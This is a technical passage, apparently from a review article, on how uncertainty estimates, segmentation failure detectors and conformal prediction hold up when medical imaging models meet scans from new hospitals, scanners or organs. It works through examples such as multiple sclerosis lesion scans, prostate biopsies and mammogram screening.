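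Some of the moves between collections also changed more than the hospital. The chest models went from a pneumonia collection to a COVID-19 collection, and the tissue models went from many organs to the digestive system. Sharifdeen and colleagues warn that equipment, patients and disease frequency all differed between collections, so the results can't show which difference altered the rankings. Other measures of calibration error preserved the rankings better in some retinal tests.

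*MVC-Bench* provides weaker evidence on temperature scaling. On external images, the ECE was lower with temperature scaling in six of the 12 combinations of model and image type. But the results with and without scaling also differed in accuracy, which temperature scaling can't change, so they must come from different training runs or contain an error. On internal images, temperature scaling raised the average ECE in nine of the 12 combinations, which suggests that the fitted temperatures were poor even there.

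Sharifdeen and colleagues also developed a training penalty that widens the gap between the correct class's logit and the others and makes that gap more even. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 12 combinations on home images, but in only 4 on external images. This is consistent with home results being a poor guide to the best method elsewhere.

The retinal study by Band and colleagues gives a more favourable result. The rank correlation between its 12 methods' published ECEs in the United States and in India is about 0.43, so methods that were well calibrated in the United States tended to remain among the better ones in India. The conditions were also much easier, because the networks had learned from tens of thousands of images instead of 16 per class, the task was the same in both countries, and most of the methods still classified more than 84% of the Indian images correctly. Rankings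 from the original site may therefore be of some use when the model still works at the new hospital. But they did not identify the best method here, since the dropout ensemble had the lowest ECE in the United States and tied for sixth place in India.

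## Segmentation of scans from other hospitals and organs

A segmentation model outlines a structure, such as a tumour or an organ, instead of naming a disease. In a brain scan, it predicts whether each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belongs to the structure, so one scan can have a million predictions, each with its own uncertainty. A radiologist correcting an outline needs to know which lesions to check, and a hospital that can review only some of its scans needs one number per patient. Software therefore has to combine the voxel uncertainties into a score for each lesion or patient, and a poor method can lead the hospital to review the wrong patients' scans.

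### How an average can hide a missed lesion

Suppose two brain scans have 1,000,000 voxels each, and a network outlines every voxel with a lesion probability above 0.5.

- Scan A has two lesions of 300 voxels. The network gives one of them a probability of 1 and outlines it correctly. It gives the other a probability of 0.4 and misses it.
- In scan B, the network outlines 10,000 voxels. It is certain and right about 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 lie along the edges of lesions and have a probability of 0.6, and 600 of them really are lesion.

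Everywhere else, the network labels the scan correctly and with certainty. The Dice score (the overlap with the expert outline) is 2 × 300 / (300 + 600) = 0.67 for scan A and 2 × 9,600 / (10,000 + 9,600) = 0.98 for scan B.

A probability of 0.4 or 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Averaged over the whole scan, the entropy is 0.0003 bits for scan A and 0.001 bits for scan B. Large lesions have long edges, which raise the average even when the outline is good. A hospital that reviewed the most uncertain scans first would therefore check B before A, although the network missed half the disease in A.

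### Multiple sclerosis scans from six cities

Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, extended the earlier *Shifts* collection with MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the brain's white matter. The task is to outline the damaged areas. The scans come from three public collections and one private one:

| City | Scanner | Annotators | Training scans | Tuning scans | Test scans |
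|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens Verio | 7 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Bordeaux | GE Discovery | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Lyon | Siemens Aera, Philips Ingenia | 7 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| Best | Philips | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Ljubljana | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Lausanne | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 2 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The first four cities are the familiar sites, with 33 test scans in total. A baseline U-Net had a Dice score of 0.63 on these scans, 0.50 on scans from Ljubljana and 0.48 on scans from Lausanne.

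Dice tends to be higher for patients with more lesion tissue, and the average lesion volume was 10 millilitres at the familiar sites, 17 in Ljubljana and 3 in Lausanne. Malinin and colleagues therefore also used a normalised Dice score, which counts each false positive voxel less heavily in patients with little lesion tissue. By this measure, the U-Net scored 0.68 at the familiar sites, 0.49 in Ljubljana and 0.56 in Lausanne, so Lausanne now looks easier than Ljubljana.

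Losses of this size may not be typical of a new hospital. Malinin and colleagues left each public site out of training in turn, then chose Ljubljana as an unfamiliar site because its loss was large. When they left out Rennes, Bordeaux or Lyon, the network scored higher at the excluded site (0.69 to 0.72) than on test scans from the sites it had trained on (0.64 to 0.66). It scored lower at the excluded site only when that site was Best (0.57) or Ljubljana (0.49).

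### The error retention curve

Malinin and colleagues measured whether the uncertainty pointed to the wrong voxels by means of an error retention curve. For one scan, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the error, which is 1 minus the normalised Dice score.
2. Sort the voxels from most to least uncertain.
3. Replace the network's answer for the most uncertain voxels with the expert's label, and calculate the error again.
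4. Continue until the expert's labels have replaced all the answers and the error is zero.
5. Plot the error against the share of the network's answers still in use, and measure the area under the curve.

In scan A above, the error under plain Dice starts at 0.33. The 300 missed voxels are the most uncertain, so the error drops to zero after the expert corrects only 0.03% of the scan, and the area is almost zero. If the network had been certain that the missed lesion was healthy tissue, the lesion's voxels would be scattered among a million other certain ones. The error would then fall slowly, and the area would be much larger.

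The table gives the results for ensembles of five networks. UNETR is a segmentation network that contains a transformer. The areas are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test scans | Normalised Dice, U-Net | Normalised Dice, UNETR | Area, U-Net | Area, UNETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sites | 0.689 | 0.714 | 1.76 | 0.63 |
| Ljubljana | 0.509 | 0.535 | 4.66 | 1.52 |
| Lausanne | 0.575 | 0.595 | 7.40 | 2.88 |

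The uncertainty probably became worse at locating errors in the Lausanne scans, perhaps because the networks were more often certain that a small lesion was healthy tissue. A larger area alone doesn't show this, because the area also depends on the number of errors. But from the familiar sites to Lausanne, the U-Net ensemble's area grew 4.2-fold, while its initial error grew only 1.4-fold. The UNETR ensemble shows the same pattern.

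Monte Carlo dropout can worsen one part of the measure while improving the other. In Lausanne, switching dropout on at test time made the U-Net's outlines worse, lowering the normalised Dice from 0.544 to 0.501. But the uncertainty located the errors better, and the area fell from 9.71 to 7.89.

All these areas are small compared with the errors, because most of a brain scan is easy background. They are also calculated on the assumption that an expert corrects single voxels perfectly, but a radiologist would also have to look at the surrounding tissue. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to show voxel uncertainty to clinicians.

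### Different annotators at each site

Some of the loss at new sites may come from the expert outlines rather than the network. Suppose specialists at one hospital outline a cube-shaped lesion as 6 voxels wide, and those at another include one more voxel on every side, making it 8 wide. The outlines contain 216 and 512 voxels, so their Dice score is 2 × 216 / (216 + 512) = 0.59. A network that had learned the first hospital's style perfectly would score 0.59 at the second, and this difference in outlining would not raise its uncertainty.

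The results from the excluded sites fit this explanation. The scans from the three French cities were made on different scanners but belong to one collection, in which seven annotators labelled each scan. Excluding one of these cities did not lower the score, possibly because the network had learned the collection's labelling style from the other two. The scans from Best and Ljubljana came from separate collections, and excluding either site lowered the score.

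The scanner may still matter. Ljubljana and Lausanne had the same scanner model, and single U-Nets scored 0.62 to 0.65 on the Lausanne scans when the training data included scans from Ljubljana, compared with 0.56 when it did not.

Annotators agreed more closely in the Ljubljana collection (Dice 0.78) than in the French collection (0.71) or the collection from Best (0.63). Careless outlines are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results on the Ljubljana scans, but the specialists there could have shared a rule that the French specialists don't use. The benchmark can't show whether such a difference explains the results, because the same specialists did not outline scans from every site.

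### Which lesions to check

Voxel errors, such as a slightly misplaced edge, change the measured volume of a lesion, while a false or missed lesion changes the count, which doctors use in diagnosis. In *Novel Structural-Scale Uncertainty Measures and Error Retention Curves*, Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022) tested uncertainty measures for both kinds of error on the 33 familiar scans and the 25 from Ljubljana, using an ensemble of five U-Nets.

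At the voxel level, the choice of uncertainty measure hardly mattered. The curve here plots Dice instead of error, so a larger area is better. Six measures, including predictive entropy and mutual information, had areas under the curve between 0.984 and 0.985, compared with 0.797 for a random order and 0.999 for a perfect order.

For whole lesions, Molchanova and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores the voxel uncertainties and compares the outlines that the networks draw:

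U = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ IoU(Ω, Ωₖ)

Ω is the lesion as the ensemble outlines it, Ωₖ is the matching lesion from network k, and K is the number of networks. IoU is the volume two outlines share divided by the volume that either one covers. If four networks have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fifth doesn't find the lesion, the uncertainty is 1 − 3.2/5 = 0.36.

To test this, they built a retention curve for lesions by removing false lesions in order of uncertainty and plotting the F1 score for lesion detection. The best version of the new measure had an area under the curve of 0.4265, compared with 0.4260 for averaging the predictive entropy over each lesion. The difference was statistically significant but would make no practical difference to a radiologist.

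Even a perfect order would have given only 0.432, mainly because a missed lesion has no outline and so no lesion-level uncertainty. These measures can help a radiologist delete false lesions, but finding missed ones still requires the voxel map. Lesion detection also got much worse at new sites. In the tests by Malinin and colleagues, which required closer overlap, the U-Net ensemble's F1 score for lesions fell from 0.28 at the familiar sites to 0.09 in Ljubljana.

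Molchanova and colleagues combined the familiar and unfamiliar scans in all their results, so the results don't show whether any of the measures worked less well in Ljubljana.

### Which patients to check

Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, used the same two groups of scans to test scores for the whole patient. Their own score estimates Dice without the expert outline. If p̂ⱼ is the network's probability for voxel j, and ŷⱼ is 1 inside the predicted outline and 0 outside it, then

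SDC = 2 Σⱼ p̂ⱼŷⱼ / Σⱼ (p̂ⱼ + ŷⱼ)

This is the ordinary Dice formula with the network's probabilities in place of the expert's labels. Background voxels with a probability near zero add almost nothing to it, however many there are. In the example above, scan A gets 600 / (300 + 420) = 0.83 and scan B gets 0.98, so the hospital would now check A first.

The ideal score is the expected Dice over every possible true outline, but a scan with n voxels has 2ⁿ of those, too many to enumerate. Borges and colleagues proved that their score is a close approximation if the voxels' labels are independent given the image. The relative error is then at most about 0.17/s, where s is the sum of the probabilities inside the predicted outline, so it is below 1% once s exceeds about 17. The main risk at a new hospital is therefore wrong probabilities, not the approximation error. If the network had given the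 missed lesion in scan A a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.4, the score would be 0.995, higher than scan B's.

The table gives the average of 1 − Dice on the scans that remain, taken over all rejection rates. Lower is better.

| Score | 33 familiar scans | 25 Ljubljana scans |
|---|---|---|
| Average softmax confidence | 0.414 | 0.600 |
| Average entropy | 0.418 | 0.595 |
| Most uncertain block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels | 0.408 | 0.603 |
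| Soft Dice Confidence | 0.282 | 0.338 |
| Perfect order | 0.262 | 0.330 |

Rejecting scans at random would leave the average error unchanged. If this U-Net was about as accurate as the one Malinin and colleagues tested, random rejection would give roughly 0.37 on the familiar scans and 0.50 on those from Ljubljana. So averaging over the scan was probably worse than random rejection on both sets, because it favours patients with few lesions, whose Dice scores tend to be low.

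Soft Dice Confidence ranked the scans from Ljubljana almost perfectly. Rejecting the 9 least confident of the 25 scans would have restored the average Dice of the familiar sites. But Borges and colleagues used the expert outlines to find this cut-off, and a new hospital wouldn't have them. The score did less well when the task was to outline the optic cup (a hollow in the optic nerve) in photographs from other collections. Ranking by the score could keep only 22% of the images at the original accuracy, while a perfect ranking could have kept 49%.

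### Aggregation that takes account of position

An average also ignores where the uncertain voxels are. A thin layer around an organ and a solid patch in the middle of it can have the same average, although the patch is more likely to be a serious error. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of aggregating uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout in ten tests, including tissue, CT scans and street scenes. Its new scores measure how much of the uncertainty lies in clusters, along edges or in areas where it varies strongly. It also fits a statistical model to several scores on familiar images, so that an unusual combination of scores counts as a warning.

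In six of the ten tests, the plain average performed close to chance at flagging unfamiliar images. It was also among the worst scores for finding bad outlines. The best for that task was a simple score that averages only the N most uncertain pixels, where N is the number of pixels in the predicted structure. In the example above, this gives 0.97 bits for scan A, from its 300 most uncertain voxels, and 0.10 bits for scan B, from its 10,000 most uncertain voxels. The combined model was nearly as good at finding bad outlines and was also among the best at flagging unfamiliar images.

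Only one dataset involved a change of hospital. In it, the networks outlined cell nuclei in bowel tissue from five centres and then from a sixth. The plain average was competitive at recognising images from the new centre, while the combined model had difficulty. But the combined model did well at finding bad outlines, because it detected errors that the network had made with high confidence. A laboratory that chose its score by how well it recognised the new centre could therefore miss the score that best found errors.

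### Failure detection across hospitals

Other methods score the finished outline without using voxel uncertainties. The benchmark *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) compared such methods with aggregated voxel uncertainty. Its best method trains an ensemble of networks, calculates the Dice score between each pair of their outlines, and averages the scores. A low average is a warning that the segmentation may be poor.

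*Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) presents a test that detects failed outlines of brain tumours with less computation than an ensemble. The test replaces the statistics of a scan's features inside the network, which reflect image style, with those of training scans and measures how much the outline changes. Combining the test with entropy gave the best failure detection from a single network, whichever of two datasets was used for training. Training the network to ignore such style changes did not improve the outlines and made the test worse at detecting failures.

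*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers prostate MRI from six sites. Five U-Nets trained at one site had a Dice score of 0.93 there and between 0.18 and 0.89 at the others. Two of the new sites used an internal coil and a 1.5-tesla magnet, but their scores were 0.63 and 0.89, so knowing the equipment would not have been enough to predict the drop in score. A second task was to outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The networks were trained on scans of healthy people, and the two test groups included people with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease.

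Joham and colleagues compared the ensemble method with scores that need only the final outline:

- The atlas score aligns the scan with labelled training scans, transfers the predicted outline to each, and takes the best Dice score with an expert outline.
- The shape score is the Mahalanobis distance between the predicted outline's shape and the shapes of expert outlines.
- The foundation-model score is a similar distance, but it uses a general image model's features from the outlined area.

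The table shows how much worse each score ranked the scans than a perfect ranking would, measured by the area under the error curve and multiplied by 100. The "pooled" columns show the results of ranking scans from all the new sites together, and the "within site" columns show the average result when each site's scans are ranked separately.

| Score | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, within site | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, within site |
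|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Shape | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Foundation model, outlined area | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Foundation model, whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Averaged over the two tasks, the ensemble ranked first in the pooled comparison, followed by the atlas, shape and foundation model (outlined area) scores. Within sites, the atlas score ranked first, the foundation model and the ensemble were about level, and shape was just behind them. The within-site differences between the atlas score and the two distance scores could be due to chance, and most of the prostate sites had fewer than 20 scans.

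Pooling scans from several hospitals can make an uncertainty score look better than it is if the score only reflects which hospital a scan came from. If one hospital's outlines nearly all have a Dice score of about 0.9 and another's about 0.2, such a score puts most of the bad outlines first without measuring the quality of any individual outline. That would be useful to a company that checks scans for many hospitals, but a single hospital needs to know which of its own scans were segmented badly, so the within-site results are a better guide for it. The *Shifts 2.0* retention curves avoid this problem because they are based on ranking voxels within one scan, but for the same reason they can't show which patients need review.

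### Organs the network has not seen

A network can also receive a scan of the wrong organ. Karimi and Gholipour (2020), in *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained one convolutional network on eight datasets. Two showed the outer layer of the fetal brain at different stages of development, one the prostate, one the heart, and four the liver (one CT and three MRI). The researchers held out scans of the pancreas, hippocampus and spleen from training.

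Their detector uses the 14 feature maps in the network's deepest layer. It calculates the maps' singular values, which summarise how strongly the features vary together, then takes their logarithms and rescales them to unit length. The result is a list s of 14 numbers for each scan. The warning score is the distance to the most similar training scan:

D = minⱼ ‖s − sⱼ‖

They compared this with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, averaged over the predicted outline. The table gives the AUROC for flagging the unfamiliar scans.

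| Training scans | Unfamiliar scans | Feature detector | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets | Pancreas, hippocampus, spleen | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Newborn brains | Fetal brains | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Two types of liver MRI | Another type of liver MRI | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Dropout entropy separated the groups only slightly better than chance, even when the network was outlining an organ absent from its training data. The feature detector separated them perfectly, but each new organ also came from a separate dataset, so the detector may have been responding partly to differences between datasets. If so, it could also flag scans from a new hospital that the network outlines well.

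The liver scans provide a limited check on this. A network trained on the two types of MRI in the table failed on the third, with a Dice score of about 0.40, and the detector flagged those scans. When Karimi and Gholipour trained on a different pair of types, the network outlined the remaining type well, with a Dice score of 0.89, and most of those scans stayed below the warning threshold. In this case the detector distinguished a harmful change from a harmless one. But all three types came from the same public collection, with 20 scans of each, so the check did not include a new hospital.

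## Conformal prediction and other methods that promise an error rate

Conformal prediction guarantees a maximum error rate, whereas the uncertainty scores described so far only rank cases or give them a probability. It turns the output of any trained model into a set of possible labels and guarantees that, for example, at least 90% of these sets will contain the right label. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s.

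### From scores to sets

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled cases that the developer did not use for training. For a tolerated error rate α, it works as follows:

1. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model finds the true label implausible. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the true label.
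2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way, and output all the labels whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. A tile with probabilities of 0.84 for tumour, 0.11 for healthy and 0.04 for inflamed gets the set "tumour", and a tile with 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets "tumour or healthy".

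The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. Suppose the new case's score for its true label is added to the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee also holds for a poor model, but with larger sets.

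Guaranteeing a low error rate requires many calibration cases. A tolerated error of 10% requires at least 9, and one of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the score needed in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so the method has to output every label for every case.

Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, is also only an average over all cases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above it for harmless moles and below it for melanomas. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each class, an approach called Mondrian conformal prediction, but each class then needs enough calibration cases of its own.

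With two classes, the coverage guarantee can be nearly worthless. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a model could reach 90% coverage by returning "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10%, so that every definite answer was wrong. They therefore object to studies that accept only the single-label sets as reliable, because the guarantee doesn't apply to that subset.

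### How far coverage can fall

Calibration cases from one hospital and new cases from another are not exchangeable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simple limit on the damage. If P is the home population and Q the new one, the paper shows that the coverage lost is at most their total variation distance, so

coverage at the new hospital ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

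The distance d is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the two populations. Suppose 15% of the home tiles are an easy kind that the sets always cover. At the new hospital, an unfamiliar kind that the sets never cover replaces them, and the other 85% of tiles stay the same. Then d is 0.15, and coverage falls from 90% to 75%, the lowest value the formula allows.

For real images, the formula often guarantees no coverage. If software can tell two hospitals' images apart with 95% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, and a 90% coverage guarantee falls to 0%. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a tighter limit that compares only the scores. If a new scanner changes the colours but not the scores, coverage doesn't fall. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens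 the limit further with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But the scores depend on the true labels, so a hospital without labelled cases can't calculate these limits.

### What weighting can repair

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee for one kind of shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new hospital's. The weight of an image x is the density ratio

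w(x) = (how common x is at the new hospital) / (how common x is at home)

In the earlier case-mix example, half the home hospital's tiles were clean and half contained crushed cells, while 10% of the new hospital's tiles were clean and 90% contained crushed cells. Each clean calibration tile gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each crushed one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The cut-off is now the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new case's own weight as if its score were infinite.

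Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, each described by five variables. With a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% on test data that they had deliberately shifted. Weighting by the known ratio brought it back to 90.8%. It varied more between repetitions, because a few heavily weighted cases do most of the work. The effective number of calibration cases is roughly

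(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is 61 for 100 tiles in the example above, half of them clean and half crushed.

A hospital never knows the ratio for its images. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell home data from shifted data, which requires no diagnoses and gave 91.0% coverage on the wing measurements. Estimating the ratio is much harder when a scanner gives every slide a new tint, because the classifier will recognise the new images almost perfectly, and few or no home images will resemble them enough to get a useful weight. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that learned ratios can reduce coverage in such cases, and caps them while setting a slightly higher coverage target. *COMPASS* (2025), which puts conformal intervals around measurements from segmented scans, also uses weights and states that its guarantee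 is only approximate when the weights are estimated.

The method also assumes that the same image has the same diagnosis probabilities at both hospitals. A change in disease frequency breaks this assumption, as explained earlier using Bayes' rule. For that case, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives different weights, based on how common each label is. Both corrections can fail when several things change together. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, which used gene activity in pancreatic cancer rather than images, class-wise conformal prediction covered 84.7% of another group of patients, with or without weighting, against a target of 95%.

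### Prostate biopsies from Stockholm

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues report the most detailed test in pathology in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). Their model used two ensembles of 30 convolutional networks each, and a further classifier that gave a result for the whole biopsy. They trained it on 6,951 prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and calibrated it on 837 more, with separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer.

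On 794 other biopsies from the trial, the model alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) by returning both labels. A pathologist would review about 13 flagged biopsies for each error avoided. With two classes and this score, the method abstains whenever the probability of cancer lies in a middle band. The improvement shows that the model's probabilities separated its errors from its correct answers well, and an ordinary abstention rule with the same band would have produced the same improvement.

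The calibration set is also too small to support the 99.9% figure. It contained 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, but a tolerated error of 0.1% requires at least 999 of each. Under the standard rule, every biopsy would have received both labels. The version that Olsson and colleagues describe removes a label only if it looks less plausible than it did for every calibration biopsy of that class. The chance of removing a true label is up to 1 in 472 for benign tissue and 1 in 367 for cancer, so the method can guarantee an error rate of only about 0.2% to 0.3%.

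Grading was much harder than detection. For the 354 cancers, Olsson and colleagues chose a confidence of 67% because an expert panel had defined consensus as agreement by two-thirds of its members. The prediction sets missed the reference grade in 28% of cases, and only 49% of the cancers got a single correct grade. At 80% confidence, the sets missed the reference grade in 18% of cases, but the share of cancers with a single correct grade also fell, to 37%.

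### Other scanners and laboratories

Olsson and colleagues then checked the guarantee on slides from elsewhere. For the scanner test, they trained the model only on images from an Aperio scanner and applied it to 449 slides that both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine had scanned. They also ran the experiment in reverse. The last column gives the number of biopsies that a statistical test needed to detect the difference from the calibration data.

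| Test biopsies | What was new | Did the guarantee hold? | Biopsies needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794, Stockholm trial | Nothing | Yes | – |
| 449, Stockholm trial | Scanner | No | 49 |
| 330, Karolinska University Hospital | Laboratory and scanner | No | 10 |
| 1,220, Stavanger University Hospital | Laboratory, scanner and grading pathologists | No | 12 |

The scanner result best isolates a single change, because the tissue, the stain and the diagnoses were identical. The guarantee held on these slides when the scanner was the one used in training. When the model trained on Aperio images was tested on Hamamatsu images, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every confidence level.

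The article is ambiguous about whether the alarm needs true labels, and the answer makes a large practical difference. The plots of observed against tolerated error require the correct diagnosis for every biopsy. But Olsson and colleagues describe the test itself, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, as comparing "the distribution of the predictions" in the two sets, which a laboratory could do without any diagnoses.

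One result suggests that the test used labels. Only 20% of the 449 slides were benign, compared with 56% of the full calibration set. A comparison of predictions alone should easily detect such a gap, yet the test found no significant difference when the scanner was familiar. This inference is uncertain because the calibration images for the scanner experiment may have had a different share of benign slides. If the test used predictions alone, its quick alarms at the other hospitals could partly reflect their share of benign biopsies, which was 33% at Karolinska and 71% in Stavanger.

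### Unusual prostate tissue

The last test set contained 179 biopsies of rare cancers and of harmless conditions that resemble cancer. The model alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, it made three and flagged 143 biopsies (80%).

This is much safer, but the guarantee failed here too, since three errors in 179 is 1.7%. The definite answers were also less reliable, because only 36 biopsies got a single label and three of those labels were wrong. That is one in 12, compared with one in 619 on the ordinary biopsies.

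Of the 108 biopsies of harmless look-alikes, the method returned both labels for 106 and only the cancer label for the other two, so it identified none of them as harmless. All 33 correct single-label predictions were for cancers. The method also produced no empty sets, which Olsson and colleagues describe as the typical sign of a case very unlike the training data. An empty set is unlikely with two classes whose probabilities add up to one, because lowering one label's probability raises the other's.

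### Coverage and set size in newer tests

Two 2026 studies report both coverage and set size after a change of site or camera. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. They trained and calibrated on APTOS and tested on 455 photographs from IDRiD, both Indian collections. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, sorted skin lesions into four classes. They developed the model mainly on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying skin camera, and tested it on smartphone photographs. The target coverage was 90% in every row, and the eye results are for a small convolutional network.

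| Images and conformal score | Coverage, home | Coverage, external | Labels per set, home | Labels per set, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, 1 minus probability | 90.5% | 65.7% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Eye, adaptive (adds up probabilities) | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| Eye, neighbouring grades only | 94.0% | 76.6% | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Skin, separate cut-off per class | 90.4% | 84.2% | 1.56 | 1.89 |

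The prediction sets grew at the external sites, reflecting some of the extra difficulty, but not enough to maintain the promised coverage. The loss of coverage also depended on the model. A larger convolutional network kept more of its coverage on IDRiD, while coverage for a transformer with the adaptive score fell from 92.0% to 63.2% on Messidor-2, a third collection.

Coverage was lowest for severe eye disease. With the simplest score, the prediction set contained the right grade for only 30.2% of the severe cases in IDRiD. Severe disease made up 18% of IDRiD and about 5% of the training images, but this change in frequency can't explain the whole loss of coverage, because coverage would still have been only about 74% without the severe cases.

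Hasan and colleagues' own method starts from the most probable grade and adds only neighbouring grades, so it can return "moderate or severe" but never "mild or severe". With the larger convolutional network and a 95% target, it raised coverage of severe disease from 75.0% to 94.5%, but the average set contained 3.03 of the five grades, which gives a doctor little guidance. The improvement depends on severe disease having a grade on either side, and it did not extend to the most advanced grade.

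### Calibrating again with local labels

A hospital can restore average coverage without retraining the model by calibrating it on the hospital's own labelled cases. Mehrtens and colleagues tested this on lymph-node tiles from the five Dutch clinics in Camelyon17, with a 34-layer convolutional network trained at three of them. Coverage held at those three but failed at the other two, and calibrating on 1,000 tiles from the new clinics restored it. Coverage also failed when the researchers kept the clinics the same and changed only the proportion of tumour tiles.

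*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did the same with 1,000 external images of blood cells and reached 90.2% coverage for a 90% target. Restoring coverage made some answers less definite. At a 95% target, 6.4% of the external sets contained more than one label, while none of the internal sets did. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of gene activity in sepsis, also found that local labels brought coverage close to its target.

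The restored guarantee still holds only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the new labelled sample to train a second model that predicts whether the first is right. If the first model predicts "tumour" and the second puts the chance that this is right at 0.7, the method calibrates with probabilities of 0.7 for tumour and 0.3 for healthy. The prediction sets can then grow where the first model tends to fail. In tests on Camelyon17, the method restored average coverage, but coverage for hard cases could still fall below the target.

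Pooling results from several hospitals can also hide low coverage at one of them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), which used patient records, explains that coverage above the target at one hospital can cancel out coverage below it at another.

### Certified dismissal of normal mammograms

For a screening programme, the number of cancers missed among the women a model clears may matter more than sets of labels. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) developed a model that dismisses the mammograms with the lowest cancer scores, so that no radiologist needs to read them. They certify an upper limit on the cancer rate among the dismissed examinations. This limit is a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest rate compatible, at 99% confidence, with the number of cancers found in that group.

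The training uses a similar bound. At the start of each pass through the training data, the software finds the highest threshold τ at which the cancer rate among dismissed images in a separate calibration set is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Each cancer image with score p then adds a penalty of

max(0, τ + 0.10 − p)

If τ is 0.05, a cancer image that scores 0.08 adds 0.07 to the penalty, and one that scores 0.20 adds nothing. The penalty pushes cancer scores away from the range in which images are dismissed, and the threshold moves as the scores change. Training updated only the last layer and left the convolutional network beneath it, already trained on mammograms, unchanged.

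Shafie and colleagues trained the model on 11,913 examinations from the United States and Australia, then tested it on a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. They chose a new threshold using a labelled fifth of the Canadian examinations and evaluated it on the other 4,797.

| Target share of cancers kept for review | Dismissed, ordinary training | Dismissed, TRUST | Certified cancer rate among those dismissed by TRUST |
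|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Target missed | 12.95% | At most 1.06% |
| 95% | 13.55% | 19.87% | At most 1.37% |

The percentages imply that TRUST dismissed about 621 women at the stricter target, one of whom had cancer. A model trained on the Canadian data dismissed 19.74% at that target and also missed one cancer, so the move reduced the saving in work by about a third. The certificate is fairly weak, because it allows about one in 94 dismissed women to have cancer, compared with about one in 40 of all the women in the test.

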